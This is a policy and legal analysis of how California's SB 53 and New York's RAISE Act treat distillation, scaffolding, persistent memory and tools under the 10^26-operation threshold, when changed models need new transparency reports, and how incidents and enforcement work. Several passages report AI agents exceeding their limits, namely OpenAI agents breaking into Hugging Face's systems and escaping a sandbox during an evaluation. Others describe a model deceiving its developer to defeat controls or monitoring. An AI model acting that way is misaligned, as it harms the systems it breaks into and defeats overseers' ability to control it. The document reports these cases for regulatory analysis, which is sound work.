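Neither current law has a rule on knowledge distillation. New York's first RAISE Act had one, but the state deleted it. A student model has its own weights and original training run, and the teacher is not a "preceding foundation model" that the developer has modified. So even under the cumulative reading, the teacher's training compute does not naturally count toward the student's total.

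Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and it writes 10^13 tokens of training text for a student with 10^11 parameters. There are three possible totals for the student:

| What counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 |
| Its training and the teacher's work in writing the text | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and the teacher's original training | 2.26 × 10^26 |

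Writing the text takes 2 × 10^25 operations, more than three times as much as training the student on it. There is a reasonable argument for counting this work, as there is for counting the generation of other synthetic data for a particular model. But the student becomes a frontier model only if the teacher's original training counts too. Curl suggested that officials may need to include it to stop developers from using distillation to avoid the law. That would require new wording. Under the current wording, the same argument would extend to any model trained on another model's answers, including answers a developer happened to collect from the web.

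If the teacher belongs to the same company, that company is already a frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher, and a large frontier developer must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But both laws require a transparency report only when a company makes a frontier model available to others. A company that kept its teacher private and released only the student would not have to publish a report for either model.

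A company that trains a student model on another company's teacher model may have no duties under these laws. Counterpoint Research gives the example of Inkling, an open model that the American company Thinking Machines built using synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 to begin the later stages of training. Any duties Thinking Machines has under these laws depend on the compute it used itself. Buying a teacher's answers from another company is more like buying data than renting a computer, so the compute that produced them probably counts toward the seller's total.

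Distillation can also overlap with fine-tuning. According to Counterpoint Research, DeepSeek used its R1 model to write examples of step-by-step reasoning and then fine-tuned six smaller models on them, four from Qwen and two from Meta's Llama. On the cumulative reading, DeepSeek would have to count the original training of the Qwen and Llama models, because it modified their weights, but not the training of R1, the source of the new reasoning ability.

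## 2025 and 2026: measured gains in capability that add little or no counted compute

The compute used to build retrieval, persistent memory and scaffolding probably doesn't count toward the statutory total, and it would add very little if it did. How much this matters depends on how much these tools improve a system, and published measurements of that improvement range from a tripling of test scores to no detectable difference.

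### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of improving a model after its initial training, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or building an agent around it. It converts each improvement into training compute because the underlying studies used different tests, and five extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than five on a reading test. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with the improvement as a model of the same family trained with C′ operations performs without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

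In one of their cases the weights stay fixed. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, outperformed its successor GPT-4 on a programming test called HumanEval once researchers ran it inside an agent called LATS. The agent explores many partial solutions, runs the code, and uses the results and the model's comments on its own failures to decide which ones to pursue. GPT-4 had only a few worked examples in its prompt. The conversion goes as follows:

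- GPT-4's training compute, on Epoch AI's estimate: 2.1 × 10^25 operations
- GPT-3.5's training compute, at about a tenth of that: C ≈ 2.1 × 10^24
- compute a plain model would need to match GPT-3.5 with LATS: C′ > 2.1 × 10^25
- compute-equivalent gain: C′ ÷ C > 10

The agent required no further training, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute on each problem.

Both laws count only the operations a developer actually used, so they never count a gain of this kind. Nobody performs the C′ operations, which are those that training a larger model instead would have required. Adding LATS to GPT-3.5 leaves its total at 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

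Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning, where required, typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. With a gain of 2.8, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would match a model trained at the 10^26 threshold without these techniques.

However, it would match that model only on that task, whereas more training compute tends to help across tasks. When researchers gave a small language model a database to retrieve text from, it became better at predicting Wikipedia articles than a model trained with 43 times as much compute, but it barely improved on two other collections of text. Davidson and colleagues also worked from published scores rather than running their own experiments. They often could calculate only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure.

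### An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automatically improves a coding agent. The first agent was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and a second model read the logs of that agent's failures and proposed one improvement. The agent wrote the improvement into its own code, and the program tested the new version on programming tasks. The program archived any version that could still edit code, even if its score had dropped, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one later.

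The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The gain came from fairly ordinary changes. The agent began to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, to start again if an attempt had changed only the test files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and the experiment added nothing to it.

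The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, all of it spent on running models rather than training them. At $2 an hour for the chip used in the earlier examples, that sum would buy 1.6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.016 percent of the threshold.

The researchers chose the best of many versions by its score on the same tasks they reported, which probably inflates the result a little. But the chosen scaffold also raised the score on Polyglot, a programming test not used in the search, from 14.2 to 28.9 percent.

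The weakness of the original agent matters more. OpenHands, a hand-built scaffold, scored 51.0 percent with the same model on the same 200 tasks. The 30-point rise is therefore roughly the difference between a crude scaffold and a good one, and a competent company would make most of that improvement before selling a product. For a regulator, the result is mainly a reason not to judge a model by its performance with poor tools.

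### Playbooks and memories

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a simple scaffold and changes what the model reads. The model attempts a task, a second instance of it looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third adds them to a growing playbook as short separate entries. The model reads the playbook before later tasks. The paper tests this on AppWorld, where an agent operates applications such as email and a file system. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 percent when the system could consult correct answers while building the playbook. It reached 57.2 percent without them, because an agent can often tell from an error message that its code has failed.

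A shorter version of the procedure processed about 40 million tokens to build a playbook from 90 tasks. Even a model with a trillion active parameters would use 8 × 10^19 operations for this, less than a millionth of the threshold. The playbook increases the compute needed for later use, since the agent took in about 366,000 tokens per task with it, compared with 172,000 without it.

Bad notes can also make a system worse. On a test of labelling items in financial filings, the score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent when the system built its notes as it worked, without access to correct answers. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop in an older design that rewrote all its notes after every task. In one step the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model had scored without notes.

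*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested persistent memory on agents that browse websites. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, without being told the result, and records what it learned as a short strategy or warning. Software retrieves the most relevant of these before the next task. The model's judgments were correct only 72.7 percent of the time on one group of tasks, but success rates on WebArena, a test of general web browsing, rose by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points with three models.

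Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.8 percent with memory, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7 percent without it. Such a comparison could give a compute-equivalent gain, but Epoch AI has no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute. Memory also reduced Flash's steps per task from 9.7 to 8.3, although judging the attempts and writing the notes took extra model calls.

Memory also made additional inference compute more useful. On WebArena's shopping tasks, picking the best of five attempts raised Flash's score from 39.0 to 42.2 percent without memory and from 49.7 to 55.1 percent with it. Two techniques that add no training compute can reinforce each other, so measuring them separately may understate what a finished product can do.

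*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that improves both its notes and its procedure for writing them. It achieved higher "training" accuracy than Agentic Context Engineering with 4.8 times fewer attempts, though "training" here means building up text, not adjusting weights. Its notes also lost less of their value when a strong model wrote them and a weaker one used them. Such notes could transfer some of what a model above the threshold has worked out to a model below it, without fine-tuning or distillation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it is working.

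The table gives scores in percent, with the same weights before and after each addition.

| What the researchers added | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold evolved on SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| The same scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Scaffold evolved on Polyglot | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
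| The same scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Playbook | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, all tasks | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| Playbook | GPT-5.1 | AppWorld, normal tasks only | 54.2 | 60.2 |
| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| Memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 57.4 |

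### When better scaffolds and stronger models leave little to gain

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that AI companies' own coding scaffolds had no clear advantage over a researcher's basic loop, despite the work the companies put into them. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, it compared the company's Claude Code with ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. With GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold.

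METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Only the first comparison is between an elaborate scaffold and a simple one. Codex is a fairly plain loop, while Triframe proposes several actions at every step and has other instances of the model rate them. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a user who checks in from time to time. METR's tasks had no user, but GPT-5 still ended many runs by offering further help.

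METR did not test a model with no scaffold, and ReAct already provides the most important thing, the chance to act and see the result. Together with the OpenHands score, METR's results suggest that the first competent scaffold brings most of the benefit and that further refinement adds little. Memory seems to be an exception, since the playbook and ReasoningBank experiments both started from ReAct-style agents and still produced gains. This is presumably because the notes held facts about particular applications and websites that the model did not have and that a better loop cannot supply.

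Some gains also nearly disappear with a stronger model. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the score of o3-mini, the model used in the search, by 16.5 points, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 1.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.2. Jenny Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence. Their SWE-bench scaffold supports the claim better, since it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the older model it evolved with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than that model with the original tools, so the tools were probably limiting its performance.

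The gains from playbooks also varied by model. On AppWorld's normal tasks, a playbook prepared in advance added 17.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6.0 for GPT-5.1. When the system also updated its playbook during the test, the gains were 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 11.6 for GPT-5.1.

Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed that prompts telling a model to reason step by step helped more recent models less. This is probably because developers now train models to do what people once had to prompt or program them to do. When they do this through reinforcement learning, the compute they use is counted, so a gain that disappears with a newer model may now come from counted compute.

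### From office tasks to catastrophic risk

The two laws name the risks that a model will give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. These experiments tested software repair, web browsing, office applications and financial paperwork, not any of those risks, and a ten-point gain on such tasks cannot be converted into a change in the risk of an attack.

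Playbooks worked best when the agent could tell whether it had succeeded. A hacker, like a programmer, gets that feedback at once, but someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks for an ambiguous laboratory result. Gains from memory and repeated attempts may therefore carry over to hacking more readily than to biology, though this is an inference from coding tests and would need direct tests to confirm it.

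Compute-equivalent gain was designed for comparing test scores, and it cannot measure the most worrying additions, which make an entirely new kind of action possible. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that combined several instances of GPT-4 with web search and laboratory robots, and could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. A language model on its own cannot operate a robot, no matter how long it is trained, so there is no C′ to calculate.

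Another limitation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 are well behind the models of late 2026. The gains carried over unevenly even between models released a few months apart, so the figures are a poor guide to what the same additions would do for a current model.

### Models on either side of 10^26

Uncounted gains matter more to the two laws because few capable models are known to be above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3, have no estimate.

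When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its test scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, because they spend extra compute on inference and their scores may no longer reflect their training compute. The more a system's performance depends on what happens after training, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether its model is above the threshold.

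In a separate forecast, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the forecast is roughly right, the laws will soon cover many more models than the handful Epoch AI could identify in 2025, including some unremarkable ones.

More training compute does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked the algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

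Some models that seem to be below the threshold, such as Cursor's Composer 2.5 and possibly Moonshot's Kimi K3, have come close to the leading models, at least in programming. Cybersecurity is closer than programming to what the legislators had in mind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, at a level that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The ranking does not show whether the model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

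## Since January 2026: duties when a covered model is changed after release

A model that has passed 10^26 operations is already covered, so its developer no longer has to work out whether memory and tools count toward the total. The developer still needs to know whether making the model more capable after release creates new duties. The provisions that could create them depend on a release, a scheduled date or an accident, and hardly at all on compute.

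Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in January with the required transparency report. In March, the developer adds persistent memory and a set of tools without changing the weights.

### When a change needs a new report

Both laws require a transparency report whenever a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to AGORA's copy of the California law, the report must list the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may include this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

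Neither law defines "substantially modified". The narrow reading of "material modifications" in the definition of a frontier model relied on the words beside it, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reporting duty has no such words beside it, so the argument for including memory and tools is stronger here. The contents of the report also support this argument, because a model that answered questions in January and operates a web browser in March has new intended uses, and its January risk assessment may be out of date.

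The developer can reply that it has released the same version with different software around it. The definition of "deploy" supports this reply because it distinguishes modification from combination with other software. On the wording alone, the developer probably still has the better argument, but this question is much closer than the one about counting compute.

Whether a change to the weights is substantial depends little on the amount of training. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens adds 0.003 percent to a total of 2 × 10^26 operations. If that fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to help with biological weapons, almost everyone would call the modification substantial.

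The rule produces an odd result near the threshold. When small daily updates take a model past 10^26 operations, the next release is a "new" frontier model and needs a report, even if it barely differs from the previous day's version. Yet the developer in the example may add months of memory and tools to a much larger model without triggering any duty.

### Gains without a release

The report is due by the time the developer deploys the model, which means giving outsiders access to it. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A model that only the developer's own staff use therefore needs no report, whatever tools they give it.

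A service can also become more capable while it is already running. In the ReasoningBank experiments, memory alone made agents better at web tasks. If a commercial agent improved in the same way between March and June as its notes accumulated, the developer would have no obvious release date for a report. The launch of the memory feature in March is an identifiable event, but the agent would not have learned anything yet. A regulator could argue that the company makes the service available afresh every day, but then every day would count as a deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a duty tied to the release of a particular version.

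The laws do not specify which earlier version a new one should be compared with, which matters when the weights change slowly. If a weekly update adds half a percentage point on a test of hacking ability, no version differs much from the one before it, but after 40 weeks the model has gained 20 points. The sensible comparison is with the version described in the last transparency report, since customers and officials still rely on that report, but a company could defend comparing each version with the one just before it.

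### The companies' own tests

Companies largely decide for themselves which changes to a model require disclosures. In its published framework for catastrophic risk, a large frontier developer must explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York requires the explanation to be detailed.

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff, stress that the commitments in a framework are legally binding, so a company that breaks one can be fined. Companies therefore have a reason to write loosely, because a precise test is easier to break. But a company that followed a reasonable published test would have a good defence if the Attorney General later thought a report was due. A test so narrow that it never applied would protect the company less, since the state can also penalise it for publishing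 a framework that does not comply with the law. Smaller frontier developers must produce the report but don't have to publish a test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, sets two conditions for a "substantial modification". The changed model must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google normally checks for this after each round of post-training (training that follows the initial run). It looks at the model's size, origin and benchmark scores, and may run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If the model meets both conditions, Google repeats the full assessment.

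Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so forty small updates would eventually show up as one large change. But the second part of the test narrows it considerably. A version that was far better at programming but still well short of Google's danger thresholds might not count as substantially modified. Users would then get no updated account of its intended uses, even though the statute requires that account for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk.

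The timing of the check matters more for memory and tools. Adding a tool involves no post-training, so it does not trigger the usual comparison. Google tries to account for scaffolding earlier, by testing a model with the scaffolding, inference compute and other additions that people will probably use with it. This works as long as Google predicts those additions well. If someone builds a much better scaffold a year later, the framework relies on monitoring after release and on safety margins set in advance. Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a model alone, so a test centred on post-training looks incomplete.

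OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, is the company's framework under SB 53 but does not use the phrase "substantially modified". For models subject to the EU's AI Act, however, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples include further post-training, a serious incident, and the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems".

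The last example is the closest either company comes to a trigger for added memory and tools. Connecting a model to a company's email accounts, code and payment systems is an integration on any ordinary reading, and it can increase risk without changing the model's weights. But OpenAI limits the rule to models covered by European law. For other covered models, the framework says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, and that these may show whether a report needs updating. California's Attorney General could fairly ask whether this explains how OpenAI decides that a model needs a new report under SB 53. OpenAI sells much the same models in California and Europe, however, so the European rule may still apply in most cases.

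OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Scheduled checks suit gradual improvement better than checks tied to releases. But OpenAI will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. The framework treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because the same model may later do more with better scaffolding. Its highest risk tier for hacking also describes a "tool-augmented model". Both companies mention tools and scaffolding when describing how they assess risk, but neither mentions persistent memory in its test for a changed model.

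Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). In its announcement, the company called for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but did not define the phrase. Anthropic wrote the new framework to comply with California's law and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI does the same with its older Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in a voluntary document is harder to enforce, because the penalty is for breaking the statutory framework. To enforce one, the state would have to show that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

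The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta, xAI and these three companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It criticized the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Vague thresholds make it hard for outsiders to say that a company should have treated a change as substantial.

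Lawyers' advice may also lead companies to leave tools and memory out of their definitions of substantial modification. Nelson Mullins recommends that developers define the term in their internal policies, and the examples it suggests (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes) are all changes to the model itself.

### Reviews, internal use and whistleblowers

Large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The review concerns the document, so a developer that has added a dozen tools since January could complete it without reassessing its model, although a test that ignored those tools would be harder to defend during the review. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

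*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, objects that California and the EU accept a snapshot of the revised document. In its list of changes for version 3.1, for example, Google says it included more detail on its risk management process, the part of the framework that contains the test for substantial modification. A reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to learn whether the test had changed. OpenAI's commitment to publish a changelog with reasons for material updates is more useful.

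The duty that best fits added memory and tools concerns a company's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. In California the company chooses the alternative schedule, while the text on the New York State Senate website requires the new state office to agree to it. The duty applies whether or not the model has been released, and regardless of the source of the risk. For example, if engineers give an unreleased model persistent memory and control of the company's computing clusters, the resulting risk comes from internal use, even though the model's weights have not changed.

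The duty is to summarise assessments, so its value depends on what the company assesses. The framework must describe how the company handles internal risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and a company that stopped following it would face a penalty. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate its risks when no outsider can check them, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because the published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. That record helps only if the truth emerges from another source.

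Employee reports are one such route. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In this part of the law, the definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. A safety engineer at a frontier developer could therefore report that new tools had made one of its smaller models dangerous, even though the company would not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

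Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could violate this rule without releasing a new version if it knew in June that memory had made its agent much better at breaking into networks, but still told customers that its January assessment described the product accurately. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt, which probably protects the January report.

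### Incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, regardless of whether the model's weights, its memory or its tools made the incident possible. There are four kinds:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
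- a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three categories require someone to be harmed first. That was deliberate, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the September 2025 amendments, which narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Only the fourth can give an early warning, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception. It also covers only deception aimed at the frontier developer, so an agent that deceives the bank using it does not qualify unless it also deceives the company that trained the model.

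In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. An intrusion like that fits none of the first three categories if it injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars. Whether the developer must report it depends on whether the agents deceived the developer and whether the test was meant to bring out that deception. The developer might not have to report an intrusion by an agent that openly ignores its limits, even though such an agent may do as much damage as one that hides what it is doing.

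### Harm through another company's agent

Suppose a software company builds an agent on the January model, which it accesses over the internet. The company adds its own memory and tools. A year later, the agent attacks a hospital network and causes $1.2 billion in damage. The company has done no training, so it is not a frontier developer.

The model's developer deployed the model to the software company, because "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software". It therefore owed a report in January. It owes no further report when the software company launches its agent, or when the agent improves, since the developer has made nothing new available. However, catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks from deployment, and a company that offers its model for use with other software can hardly claim that such combinations are unforeseeable, so the developer should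 have considered them in January.

Both laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Courts usually treat a contribution as material if it is more than trivial, even if it isn't the main cause. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the scaffold would have solved nothing without a model, although better scaffolding more than doubled the model's success rate and so, in one sense, produced more than half the final successes. Nearly any agent whose model chooses the actions depends on that model in the same way. The exclusion therefore gives little protection to the developer of the model behind an agent, as does the similar clause in SB 1047.

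The other parts of the definition are more likely to decide the outcome. The table varies the facts of the hospital attack.

| What happened | Does the exclusion apply? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model found the weakness and carried out the attack unsupervised, causing $1.2 billion in damage | No | Yes |
| A separate program caused the same damage, and the model only wrote daily summaries for the attackers | Yes | No |
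| The model carried out the attack, but a criminal checked and approved each step | No | Probably not, because a human meaningfully supervised it |
| The model attacked unsupervised, caused $300 million in damage and injured nobody | No | Probably not, because the damage was below $1 billion |

The third case shows a gap in the definition of catastrophic risk. Expert-level help to a human counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so if a criminal closely supervises the agent, the attack may fall outside the definition.

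Even in the first case, the harm alone does not put the developer in breach. The developer must report the incident by each state's deadline, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. It faces a penalty if it fails to report, or if it promised in its framework to monitor customers for such attacks and did not. New York's act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. The developer could use that clause to blame the software company, but this would be a weak defense against a charge of reporting late or ignoring its own framework.

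### Enforcement and guidance so far

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had made an early accusation that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The accusation concerned safeguards, not when a changed model needs a new report.

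Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI had asked the state to add rules to SB 53 after its security incidents that summer. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation alone does not make the suit an SB 53 enforcement action, because the act has no general requirement that safeguards be adequate. A claim under the act would have to allege that OpenAI violated its own framework, failed to file a required document or report, or made a misleading statement.

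OpenAI's framework could support a claim of the first kind. The security section of the May version reads, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. If the agents in July had wider access, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had not complied with its framework. OpenAI could answer that a default allows exceptions, or that an agent's escape doesn't prove there was no sandbox.

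New York cannot enforce its act until January 1, 2027, but is preparing to. EconoTimes reports that the Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on November 10. The Attorney General's new unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, was still hiring a week later. Registration will provide little information about changed models, because the required statement covers mainly companies' owners, addresses and contacts. Besides implementing the existing duties by regulation, the Department's new office may consider additional reporting requirements that would further safety and transparency. It could use that power to require notice when a developer adds persistent memory or new tools to a model already in service.

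California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power. Its first anonymised summary of incident reports, due from January 2027, may show how developers have interpreted the four categories. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53, lists choices California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Until California makes them, a developer's own published test remains the most specific rule on when a changed model needs a new report.

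## Late 2026: the official review and proposals to redraw the definitions

Only the California Legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. The state's Department of Technology advises it on changes, and the department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the RAISE Act, but it has little room to use them to widen the law. The governor, several California legislators and members of Congress have proposed new rules for frontier developers. Most of these proposals would change what developers must do, and only a few would change which models or companies the definitions cover.

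### California's review

Each year, the California Department of Technology must review how SB 53 defines three terms (a frontier model and the two classes of developer) and recommend any changes it thinks necessary. The State of California's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

The department may comment on the phrase "substantially modified version" but does not have to, because it is not one of the three definitions under review. The phrase determines whether a developer must publish a new report after adding memory or tools to a covered model. The department's consultation form had one box for each definition and another for optional input. The department said it might publish the responses with respondents' names. It stopped accepting responses on June 1, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face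 and most of the proposals below were made. Its report can still cover later events, because the department must also assess recent evidence and developments.

The statute's stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and for "frontier developer" to cover developers of such models "who are themselves at the frontier". This wording implies that a company can develop a frontier model without being at the frontier, as a hospital does when it lightly fine-tunes one. The department therefore has good grounds to recommend stating explicitly that a company counts only the compute it used itself.

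### How the criteria bear on a capability test

The department must also weigh public input and four other considerations. A test of what a system can do after release does badly on two of those four, well on a third, and unpredictably on the last.

Companies should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training or deployment, whether the law will apply to them. Suppose a developer releases a model that fails a capability test, and a year later a better scaffold enables it to pass. Nobody could have known this at release. A legislature could reduce the problem by giving the developer several months' notice before any duties began. The statute calls for early determination only "if possible", so the department may accept somewhat later determinations if they are more accurate.

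The determination should also be simple. A company can count operations from its own records, but a capability test requires someone to choose the tasks, the scaffold and the amount of inference compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same weights, solved 20 percent of a set of software problems in a crude scaffold and about 50 percent in a good one. If the legal threshold were 40 percent, the model would meet it in the good scaffold but not in the crude one.

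Outsiders should be able to check the result, which is easier with a capability test than with a measure of training compute. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, while outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three. Capability tests lose this advantage for models that a company uses only internally, unless the state can send in its own testers.

Finally, the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the recommendations must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. International practice gives less direction. The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, and the EU regulator can also consider benchmark results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that governments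 still disagree on key definitions and scope.

### What New York could do by regulation

Neither state defines "material modifications", and agencies routinely explain undefined technical terms. The main limit on New York's new office comes from *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The court objected that the council had balanced health against economic interests on its own authority, written its code with almost no legislative guidance, and acted on a subject on which the Legislature had repeatedly failed to agree.

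By that standard, the office could safely settle counting questions, such as how to treat merged weights or synthetic data that a developer generates for a particular model. The Legislature already chose the quantity to measure, and measuring it takes technical knowledge. The office could also say that a modification is material only if it changes the weights. A rule that also covered adding memory or tools would be easier to challenge and would have little effect, because building them takes little compute.

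A regulation that counted customers' use as training, or that classified models as frontier models by their test scores, would probably fail because it would replace the Legislature's measure with the agency's own. Counting a teacher model's original training compute toward a distilled student would also be risky, since the Legislature enacted a distillation rule in 2025 and repealed it in 2026.

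The office would have a stronger legal basis for defining "substantially modified version", because the phrase affects only companies that the act already covers and the surrounding words do not limit it to changes in the weights. Alternatively, the office could use its power over reporting to require a short notice of such additions, without calling the result a new version.

### Two studies and a narrow threshold

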